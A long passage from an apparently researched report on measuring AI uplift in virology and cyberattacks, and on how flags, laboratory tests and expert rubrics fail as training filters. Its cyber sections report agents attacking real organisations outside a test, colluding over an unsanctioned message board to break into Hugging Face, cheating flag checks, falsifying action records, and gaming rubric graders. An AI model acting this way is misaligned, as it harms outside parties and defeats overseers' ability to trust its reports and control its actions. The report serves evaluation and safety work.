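Harmless procedures are covered in textbooks, videos and forums, while hazardous ones may have few public instructions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) shows how much one document can matter. Novices with language models did better than those with only the internet on seven of eight sets of written and programming tasks. On the eighth, a long virology task, every participant received the published paper that described the central method. Novices without models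 scored 58.2% and those with models 53.4%, a statistically insignificant difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that participants could read the method in the paper instead of having to search for it, though the instructions for this task were also missing a part.

### Written questions about laboratory work

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) asks about practical problems in virology labs, such as why an experiment failed. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, says that virologists with PhD-level training wrote the test's 322 questions. The *Beam* report counts 279, of which 172 need images, so published scores may not all be based on the same set of questions.

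In the format Zhang and colleagues used, each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Guessing succeeds once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten. Even an expert who judged each statement correctly 80% of the time would get a seven-statement question fully right only 21% of the time, if the errors were independent.

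Experts do score about that. Zhang and colleagues give an expert average of 22.2%, and the *Beam* report gives 21.1% for the questions without images. The answer key depends on the judgement of the specialists who wrote and reviewed the questions. When most experts miss most questions, it is hard to know how often the key is wrong without running the experiments.

Language models overtook the experts in early 2025. According to a METR post (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with language models scored 27.7% on the VCT, compared with 5.1% for novices without them. The novices with models also outscored the experts, but the time limits favored them: they had up to 90 minutes per question, while the experts had 15 to 30.

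Models do well on related tests too. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers pathogens that biosecurity experts chose because of their potential use in weapons. Experts scored 31.0% on it, and language models working alone averaged 41.1%. On a test of molecular biology techniques and troubleshooting, experts scored 32.5% and the best model scored 49.2%. So models still lead experts, as they do on the VCT, when the questions are closer to the hazard, at least on written tests.

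Other written substitute tasks, such as BioLP-Bench, ask what is wrong with a laboratory procedure. ProtocolQA, part of FutureHouse's LAB-Bench, is a multiple-choice test with one correct answer per question. Its scoring caused a separate problem in OpenAI's test of gpt-oss.

A computer can mark thousands of these answers in minutes, so a written substitute is fast enough to use as a filter. But self-training on the VCT would mainly reward choosing among an expert's statements, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, warns that accuracy on written tasks may not predict performance in a laboratory. Now that models beat experts on written tests, a high score is a reason for concern, but it doesn't show how much a model would help someone doing laboratory work.

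### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues tested this directly in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests switched off.

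The participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Apart from safety training, staff gave them only goals, so they had to work out which procedures and materials to use. They could try each task as often as they liked.

The five tasks together modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with harmless materials. Participants measured small volumes of liquid, grew human cells, assembled DNA, produced a harmless virus that makes cells glow, and measured RNA. Success was judged from instrument readings. For example, a machine counted living cells, and sequencing showed whether the assembled DNA was correct. Two coordinators shuffled the samples from both groups so that the staff who measured them didn't know who had used a model.

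The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to conclude much. Hong and colleagues calculate that, given the observed success rate without models, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

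Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models would multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Language models could therefore plausibly reduce the chance of success by about a quarter or more than double it. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

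Other results suggest that the models helped a little. Among participants with models, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Four of the tasks were made up of 22 steps in total, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

The models were least reliable on DNA assembly, where they often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Participants with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than those without, but were about as likely to ask for the right ones. Someone who only read the models' suggestions might well have accepted many of the wrong ones.

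The benefit was much larger in Zhang and colleagues' written study, which used models from the same period. Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% with models, or roughly 3.4 times, which is still far more than 1.4. Zhang and colleagues describe the increase as 4.16 times, which appears to be a ratio of odds. The comparison between the two studies is rough because their tasks and participants differed, and only ten people answered most of Zhang and colleagues' written questions.

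Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. Written tests may not measure what makes laboratory work hard, such as handling materials and seeing whether cells are healthy. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits this explanation. Or novices may not elicit a model's best answers. On Zhang and colleagues' molecular biology test, novices with models scored 25.3%, about half what the best model scored alone. But in the laboratory trial, people who used the models more were not measurably better at growing cells, so more use alone may not help.

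Which explanation is right matters for self-training, because self-training changes the model but not the person using it. If clumsy handling or poor questions hold novices back, a trial like this could give the same result before and after training even though the model's answers had improved. Hong and colleagues also caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, because models and people's skill in using them keep improving.

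### One untested step

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a beginner could bake bread with a model's help, but the test kitchen has no oven. The kitchen can test four steps: weighing the ingredients, mixing the dough, letting it rise and shaping it. If beginners manage each step 80% of the time, and the steps are independent, the share who end up with a well-shaped loaf is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 41%

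Nobody has tested the baking step. If beginners would succeed at it 90% of the time, 37% of them would produce good bread, but if they would succeed 10% of the time, only 4% would. Testing the first four steps more thoroughly would not narrow this ninefold range.

Multiplying the percentages assumes that success at one step does not affect the chance of success at another, but a careful beginner is probably better at all of them. If the same 80% of beginners succeeded at every step, 80% would have a well-shaped loaf, and if no beginner failed more than one step, only 20% would. Without the independence assumption, and with a baking success rate between 10% and 90%, the share who produce good bread could be anything from 0% to 80%.

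Repeated attempts also change the result. If beginners had three independent tries at each of the four tested steps, 97% would get as far as a well-shaped loaf, so overall success would depend almost entirely on the baking. But another try helps only if the beginner notices that the previous one failed.

The laboratory trial illustrates this problem. About 62% of all participants grew the cells successfully, but only 6% completed all three core tasks. An evaluator who tested only cell growing and treated it as representative would have overestimated the novices' success about tenfold.

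The 41% is still useful as an upper limit, because adding another necessary step can't raise the total. This limit applies to a hazardous task only if the tested steps are no harder than their hazardous counterparts and every way of completing the task requires those counterparts.

Even Hong and colleagues' trial left steps out. Participants did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of using the product of one in the next. The DNA task was also simpler than usual. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a repeat of the trial found that models made novices five times as successful, a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely. The missing steps may partly explain why the second increase is smaller, but an outbreak also depends on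 whether anyone tries to cause one, so the forecast doesn't isolate how well the skill transfers.

### Calibrating a filter in the laboratory

An evaluator can have trained scientists carry out the model's answers, to test the answers themselves and not a novice's ability to follow them. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes such an experiment with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. GPT-5 proposed changes to a routine method for joining pieces of harmless DNA and copying them in bacteria. Scientists tried each proposal and compared the number of bacterial colonies that grew with the number from the standard method.

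They tested 44 versions of the joining step over five rounds. After each round, the model received the best results and proposed a new batch. The procedure resembles self-training, except that the results went into the model's prompt and did not change its weights. Combined with a separate improvement to how the bacteria take up DNA, the best version produced 79 times as many verified copies as the standard method from the same amount of DNA.

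Even this real test was sometimes wrong. The scientists ran each proposal only once at first, so choosing the highest results favoured luck as well as quality, and many of the best eight showed smaller gains when retested. Some proposals gave very variable results, so one lucky run could advance a whole family of them to the next round. OpenAI confirmed the final results with three independent experiments.

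Scientists can use a harmless laboratory task to estimate how often a cheaper grader is wrong, if they repeat the task enough times. Suppose a model writes 40 harmless procedures, and scientists run each one three times and find that 20 work and 20 don't. A language-model judge that has only read the procedures accepts 18 of the working ones (a true-acceptance rate of 90%) and 4 of the others (a false-acceptance rate of 20%). If 5% of the answers in a later self-training run were right, a filter with these rates would produce a training set in which 19% were right.

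That figure is uncertain because it depends on 4 mistakes in 20. The 95% confidence interval for the false-acceptance rate runs from about 6% to 44%, so even if the true-acceptance rate is exactly 90%, the correct share of the training set could be anywhere from 10% to 45%. To narrow that range, the evaluator should probably use much of the laboratory's time to test procedures that fail.

Error rates measured on harmless tasks apply to hazardous procedures only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistake on both. A judge that refuses to grade dangerous-looking answers, for example, will fail on hazardous procedures in a way that it doesn't on harmless ones.

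The same laboratory would be far too slow to serve as the filter itself. In OpenAI's experiment, each cycle tested eight to ten proposals and took one or two days. At that pace, the 120 runs in the calibration example would take 12 to 30 days. Zhou and colleagues' single round of self-training involved 12,000 programs, and one team would need three to eight years to check that many procedures once each.

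Robots could shorten this, but they introduce their own errors. OpenAI's partners built a robot that carried out both the standard method and one of GPT-5's improved versions. The improvement was 2.13-fold when the robot ran the procedures and 2.39-fold when human scientists did, but the robot's colony counts were about ten times lower. A filter that required a fixed number of colonies would reject good procedures when the robot ran them, so the evaluator would have to compare each result with the standard method on the same robot.

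Vaccaro and colleagues propose a similar approach that combines cheap written tests with expensive trials with people. Researchers would use past trials to learn how written test scores relate to how much a model helps its users. They could then estimate how much a new model would help from its written scores, and run another trial only as a spot check or when the estimate was worrying. This would need comparable trials of several models, and large trials take months to plan and run.

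### Chemistry

Little seems to have been published on whether success at harmless chemistry predicts success at hazardous chemistry. Hong and colleagues' trial and OpenAI's laboratory experiment both concerned biology. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) includes chemical security, but it tests knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that even a reduced score on it does not show that a model has lost the hazardous capability. OpenAI reports that an update to GPT-Rosalind, its life-science research model, improved its answers to complex medicinal chemistry questions. This is the developer's own result, and better answers to legitimate research questions would not by themselves show that the skill transfers to hazardous chemistry.

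Practice on a harmless substance should help somewhat with a hazardous one, because weighing, heating, separating and purifying recur throughout chemistry. But a single difficult reaction can decide whether a whole procedure succeeds, and success on a surrogate that leaves out that reaction doesn't show that the model can complete the procedure.

Researchers could study part of the question safely by having the same novices make aspirin, soap and a textile dye with a model's help, then checking whether success with two predicts success with the third. If it doesn't, an evaluator would have little reason to trust success with any of them as a predictor of success with a hazardous substance.

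## Cyber exercises in place of live targets

Cyber evaluators can let a model attack a sealed practice system and have a program record whether the attack worked. This success signal can be almost as exact as the hidden tests in the programming example. Evaluators are less sure how well the practice system represents a real one and whether the exercise is actually sealed.

### What a captured flag proves

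In a *capture-the-flag challenge*, the evaluator hides a piece of data, called the flag, in a system with a weakness, and the model has to exploit the weakness to retrieve it. A program grades each attempt by comparing the submitted flag with the hidden one. If the flag is a string of 16 random characters, each with 16 possible values, a guess has about one chance in 18 quintillion of being right. The check therefore accepts almost no failed attempts, which matters most when successes are rare.

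Even so, a correct flag proves only that the right string reached the grader. It usually means that the model broke into the target, but the model may instead have found the designer's notes or used access left open by an earlier attempt. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes something similar to the second case, in which one model saved time and money by using the progress another model had already made in a target system. A flag captured this way would credit the later model with the earlier one's work, so an evaluator should restore the target after every attempt.

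Even rare shortcuts can spoil a training set. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts, solves the challenge properly in 10 of them, and finds a leaked flag in 1% of the other 990. The filter keeps 10 real solutions and about 10 shortcuts. The model may then learn the shortcut faster than the skill, because the same shortcut can work on many challenges while each real solution works on only one.

### From single challenges to whole networks

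The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models on many capture-the-flag challenges. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. But even these challenges test one skill at a time, while a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines and takes human experts hours, days or weeks.

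A *cyber range* tests the whole sequence. AISI describes its ranges as simulated networks in which experts arrange weaknesses into a chain that starts once the attacker has some network access. The best-known range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps that end with control of an entire company network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

AISI's results during 2026 show how quickly models caught up with the difficulty of its cyber ranges. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved at a particular point in its development.

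| Range | Model | Reported | Completed runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 |
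| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

The May figures come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and the December run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

Ten attempts are too few to rank models that score 3 and 6. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 7% to 65% for three successes and from 26% to 88% for six, so the newer checkpoint may have scored higher by chance. The Zero Energy results are much more certain, because twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true rate of at least about 74%.

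Counting only finished runs also misses much of what a model can do. In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model that succeeded at each step 90% of the time would finish only 3% of its runs. Raising its success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the share of finished runs from 30% to 60%. These figures are illustrative, since real steps differ in difficulty, but a filter that keeps only finished runs would leave a fairly capable model with almost nothing to learn from. The evaluator can place a separate flag at each step and train on partial successes.

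A model may also fail a run for reasons largely unrelated to the ability being tested. The Cooling Tower range focuses on the computers that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-network sections. A newer checkpoint finished the range a month later.

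Zero Energy is harder than the other two ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the range has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building and securing it, and that the models solved it the first time AISI used it. Grading was simple despite the lack of a planned solution, because the models had to recover one specific secret that gave control of the network's research section.

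Ranges are slow and expensive compared with single challenges. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 per solution for GPT-6 Astra. Zhou and colleagues' single round of self-training included 12,000 programs, and the same number of range attempts would cost about $2 million at the lower price. Unlike laboratory tests, these attempts could run side by side on separate copies of the network. An evaluator would probably still filter with short challenges and save the ranges for the final score.

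### Differences that inflate the estimate

Nobody defends a range, which is its biggest difference from a well-run company network. In April, AISI said that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive software, and that models were not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. It therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Zero Energy added automated protection on individual machines, but no person or AI system responded to attacks. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence authority, said that the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team.

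Ignoring how noisy an attack is does more harm in training than in a one-time test. If loud methods are quicker and the filter checks only whether the flag was captured, the training set will be mostly loud attacks. The model's score on the range could then rise while its chance of success against an alert defender falls.

Some evidence suggests that breaking in and staying unnoticed can improve separately. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an outside evaluation, found that GPT-6 Astra's cyber capability had increased sharply, but that it scored 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also failed to successfully attack any fully hardened target. This is one comparison by one evaluator, but it suggests that a range without defenders can show a large gain that would be smaller on a defended network. An evaluator could count a run as a success only if it triggers few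 alerts, which a computer can also check, but the model might then learn the gaps in that alarm system.

A capture-the-flag challenge is also designed to be solved. A model that knows this has good reason to keep trying, while a real attacker may spend days on a system with no usable weakness. The chain of weaknesses in The Last Ones gives models the same advantage. The Zero Energy result is more informative because AISI had not planted a route for the models to find.

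A configuration error gave the models a better starting position in Zero Energy than AISI intended. They could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, although they still had no login details. The result is therefore good evidence of what the models can do from inside such a network, but only weak evidence that they could get in. Mathur reports that AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

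People often publish solutions to capture-the-flag challenges and details of known software flaws, so a model may have seen the answers in training. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, so it built another test from 20 serious vulnerabilities disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that memorized answers do not explain all of its lead.

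A flag check can't distinguish a remembered solution from one the model worked out. If the filter accepts many remembered solutions, self-training mainly teaches the model to recall them more reliably. The evaluator can detect this by measuring the final score on challenges written after the model's training data was collected. If the score rises on old challenges but not on new ones, the gain probably came from memory.

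### Differences that deflate the estimate

Other features of these exercises make a model look less capable than it is. For its single challenges, AISI usually limits a model to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so that results stay comparable over time. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. On The Last Ones, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit.

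Low token limits are a particular problem when comparing a model before and after self-training. If the model learns to work more efficiently, its solution may now fit within the limit, and its score will jump even though it could already solve the task. Without a limit, the test may be too easy to show any gain. AISI found success rates so high without the token limit that it could no longer estimate the length of tasks the models could complete.

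AISI also used fairly simple software to run the models on its individual challenges, and no one guided the models during the Zero Energy runs. Better tools, a larger budget or human guidance might have produced better results. AISI described its December results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post.

That description fits the models' ability within the simulated network, but the results don't establish a minimum for their ability against a network with a security team. They also don't show that a typical organisation is safer than the range. Haigh noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks, and attackers who don't care whom they attack can look for the weakest. With a large budget and a capable user, a model can probably do more against small, poorly defended networks than the ranges suggest, and less against closely watched ones.

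Zorz lists several features that real networks usually have and Zero Energy lacked, including cloud services, real users and old systems that nobody has cleaned up. These differences could make the estimate too high or too low. A smaller network gives the model less to search, but it also lacks the ways in that old systems and careless users provide.

### When the exercise is not sealed

A cyber exercise is a safe substitute for a live target only if the agent stays inside it. An agent here is a model that runs commands and uses software tools over many steps. In 2026, several evaluators found that their agents had acted outside the exercise.

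AISI had one such incident while running a single cyber challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Of the 19 such actions AISI counted, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its misuse filters switched off, took the other two. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

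To make the exercise more realistic, AISI had given the agents internet access like a real attacker's, so they did not have to escape from a sealed network. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reassessed how it designs its tests. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, but the configuration error in that range shows that even an offline exercise may lack the internal barriers its designers intended.

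Self-training needs so many attempts that even rare failures of isolation are likely to occur. If one run in a thousand went beyond the exercise, a round of 12,000 attempts would produce about a dozen such runs. AISI's rate was 8%, but that figure comes from one challenge with internet access and shouldn't be applied to other exercises. If going outside the exercise helps an agent find the flag, a filter that checks only the flag will keep the run, and training on it will teach the model to do it again.

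### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a public set of attack exercises, and each agent was supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

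Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had been given impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers had included these by mistake, because it is sometimes hard to tell whether a weakness can be exploited. The agents found a way to produce the correct flag for any task without attacking the target, which took them less than four hours according to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

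The agents then spent days on a check that OpenAI had not implemented. They expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and reject any flag that they had not obtained through the intended weakness. Without that check, METR believes, the scorer would have accepted the flags.

METR concluded that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer graded them. Stealing the answers seems to have mattered less, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

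This conclusion rests on about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable, so its counts are approximate. It didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training, but it mentions OpenAI's account that agents had used unsanctioned message boards during training since May.

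### A flag as a training signal

As a filter, the ExploitGym scorer would have accepted every flag that an agent produced with the general cheat. It would still have compared the strings perfectly, but its false-acceptance rate could have risen from almost zero to almost 100% as the cheat spread. The pattern is the same as in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, except that nobody planted this flaw.

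Impossible tasks make the problem worse, because every success the filter accepts on them is a cheat. In group-based reinforcement learning, one cheat among honest failures earns an above-average reward, so a few impossible tasks could teach a model to cheat on tasks it could have learned to solve.

Impossible tasks are also useful for detecting cheating, since no agent can capture their flags legitimately. An evaluator could add a few on purpose, but the July incident suggests a risk, because impossible tasks led many agents to start looking for cheats. It would be safer to keep them out of training and use them only in a well-isolated final test.

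Another possible safeguard, which the agents expected, is to check how each agent obtained its flag. This requires an accurate record of what the agent did. METR found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 records, about 7% of those it examined. All the cases it found were small tests of the technique, but it could not rule out subtler ones. A grader that relies on such records needs a copy made where the agent cannot alter it.

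Requiring the intended route also produces false rejections. While working on OpenAI's test of recently disclosed vulnerabilities, GPT-6 Astra found and used two that nobody had reported before. Rejecting that attack because the test's designers had not planned it would discard evidence of a more worrying ability. Zero Energy had no intended route. Without one, the grader has to judge whether the agent overcame the target's defences or found a fault in the exercise. The grader is a person or another model working from a very long record, so it can again be fooled.

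METR noticed that agents tried to falsify their actions but made little effort to hide their written reasoning, although a scorer with the full record could read both. METR isn't sure why, but one explanation it considers is that reinforcement learning had taught the agents that they didn't need to hide their reasoning from scorers. If that is right, training teaches a model both how to do the task and which parts of its work the grader checks.

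Scoring by flag could also have led an evaluator to underestimate these agents. An agent that never submitted a flag for its impossible task would have scored zero, even if it had helped break into a real company.

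## Rubrics written by experts

Specialists may know what a hazardous laboratory procedure must contain to work, even though it has no equivalent of the captured flag that shows success in a hacking exercise. They can write this down as an *expert rubric*, a list of criteria that a person or a model uses to score each answer.

### How experts write and apply a rubric

Much of the research on rubrics uses HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion describes one expectation and is worth a positive or negative number of points. The grader decides which criteria an answer meets, adds up their points and divides by the most the answer could have earned. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used rubrics of this kind to score 3,474 of Google's AI-written medical summaries. The median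 summary had 12 criteria, and about 30% of all criteria described content to avoid. A language model judged each criterion in a separate request.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) advises that a criterion should test one thing, have a true-or-false answer and contain everything the grader needs. "Mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa" is better than "mentions the capital of Canada", because the grader doesn't have to know the capital. The paper also suggests choosing criteria so that the model fails about half of them. This helps training because some answers need to score better than others, but a score of 50% then reflects the choice of criteria as much as the model's ability.

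Authors can find gaps in a rubric by trying it on several different answers. In an example from *RubricCraft* (2026), three attempts at a spreadsheet task all showed the right totals. One used a live formula and another a pasted number that would not update, but they received the same score because no criterion distinguished them.

### How far experts agree

Before a model takes over the grading, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends checking that experts who apply the rubric separately reach the same verdicts. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

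κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of criteria. Chance would have produced about 50% agreement, so kappa was 0.51, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The physicians' total scores for the same answer differed by 0.235 on average, where a perfect answer scores 1. If a filter has a pass mark, a difference that large could often change whether an answer enters the training set.

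Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly all answers are wrong. If two graders each reject 95% of answers at random, they agree 90.5% of the time, but their kappa is zero.

Partly right answers seem to be the hardest to score. In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026), four people marked physics exams. Their reliability (1 is perfect) was 0.92 for students who did very well or very badly and 0.28 for those in between. The middle group had only three students, and this statistic also falls when the true scores are close together, so the real difference is probably smaller. Still, a model is likely to give many partly right answers on hazardous tasks it can barely do.

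Model graders agree with physicians slightly less than physicians agree with one another. On 52 English cases in *JHealthBench-L*, model graders scored between 0.667 and 0.674 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.728 for pairs of physicians. Research plans may be harder to grade. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three leading models applying rubrics to such plans had kappas of only 0.37 to 0.42.

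### Who may see the rubric

Like any answer key for a hazardous task, an expert rubric is sensitive because it can reveal much of the answer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on a set of medical questions. Before training, the model earned about 25% of the available points. With the rubric in its prompt, it earned 75%, more than it reached without the rubric at any point in training.

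An evaluator would therefore have to keep a hazardous rubric away from the model under test and from anyone who doesn't need it. A model grader would have to run on computers that the evaluator controls, or every grading request would send the rubric to an outside company.

Making the rubric vaguer reduces this risk but makes the grading less reliable. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, scored 490 pairs of correct and false medical answers using one general rubric and two more specific sets. The choice of grader model mattered much more with the general rubric, because the grader had to supply the medical knowledge. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that most of a rubric's value came from the official answer it contained. On the same scale of reliability, model graders reached 0.880 with the full rubric, 0.888 with only the official answer and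 0.628 without it. The official answer therefore does the most to make grading consistent, but for a hazardous task it is also the most dangerous part of the rubric to write down.

Secrecy also means that fewer specialists can check the rubric, so a missing criterion is more likely to go unnoticed.

### Adding up points or requiring every step

Suppose a harmless procedure has twenty steps, all of them essential, and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. The model would average 95% on a rubric that gives one point per step. But if the steps are independent, the whole procedure would work only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

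| Chance that each step is right | Average rubric score | Whole procedure works |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 95% | 36% |
| 97% | 97% | 54% |
| 99% | 99% | 82% |

A filter with a pass mark of 90% would allow up to two wrong steps. At 95% accuracy per step, it would accept 92% of the answers, but only 39% of those would work, barely better than with no filter. The average score can also understate progress. If training raises accuracy per step from 95% to 97%, the rubric score rises by two points, but the success rate rises by 18.

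A single wrong quantity can be enough to ruin a procedure. Phosphate-buffered saline is a common solution for rinsing cells, and one litre contains 8 grams of sodium chloride and small amounts of three other salts. Suppose a ten-point rubric gives:

- one point for naming the four salts
- four points for their amounts
- five points for dissolving them, adjusting the acidity, topping up to one litre, sterilising the solution and labelling the bottle.

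An otherwise perfect answer that calls for 80 grams of sodium chloride scores 90%. The solution would be salty enough to draw water out of the cells and shrivel them.

Partial credit is still useful for measuring progress. *ChemArgus* (2026), a chemistry test, awards points for each derivation, so a solution with nine of ten right earns nine tenths of the credit. On a task that no model completes, such a score can show whether one model gets further than another, but it isn't the model's chance of success.

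Requiring every step avoids the false acceptance in the saline example, but small grading errors then add up. If the grader wrongly marks 5% of correct steps as wrong, it will reject 64% of flawless twenty-step answers. Physicians often disagree about single criteria, so this would be a serious problem for a long rubric.

A compromise is to make only some criteria compulsory. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the content score to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. Otherwise the points add up as usual. This works only if the experts can identify the essential steps in advance, which is harder for a procedure that nobody can test.

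*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested how much the method of combining criteria matters in reinforcement learning. Researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics whose points were added up. Its score on the detailed criteria for each conversation, the kind it trained on, rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physicians' separate criteria for whether the advice was appropriate fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case.

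The researchers had found the flaw in the reward by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, so an answer with both changes could still earn a higher reward than the original.

Grouping the same criteria and giving credit only if every criterion in a group was met recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Adding a "failure clause" to each group, which cancelled the group's credit if the response had a serious fault such as delaying urgent care, brought the score to 36.8. That is better than 26.0 but far below the untrained model's 54.1, so adding up points explains only part of the damage. A language model, not a clinician, assigned all these scores.

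### Misapplied rubrics and incomplete ones

The saline answer could also get full marks in two ways. The grader might give the point for "8 grams of sodium chloride" because the answer states some amount of it. Or the rubric might ask only for "an amount for each salt", and the grader would be right to give the point. A better grader would fix only the first problem.

Mahmoud and colleagues separated these problems by training a model against one grader and checking its answers with a panel of three stronger models from different companies. They ran the experiment with a weak grader and a strong one, on medical and science questions. For each criterion that the model had newly learned to satisfy, they checked whether all three panel models rejected the training grader's verdict.

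| Training grader | Medical: new credits the panel rejected | Science: new credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria, a figure that did little to predict the problems that followed. It wrongly gave credit in three kinds of cases, about equally often: when an answer met only part of a requirement, when it only implied what was required, and when it gave a related idea instead of the exact one. The strong grader gave about a seventh as many wrong credits, in nearly the same proportions across the three kinds.

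Splitting a compound criterion into parts makes a grader less likely to give full credit to an answer that meets only half of it, but it also lets the model earn points for each part separately. An evaluator could have the grader judge each part and then use a program to award credit only when every part is present.

The strong grader applied the rubric fairly well, but training against it still made the medical answers worse. The panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't.

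| Medical answers, strong grader | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rubric satisfied | 29.2% | 42.7% |
| Completeness (out of 7) | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness (out of 7) | 4.85 | 4.00 |
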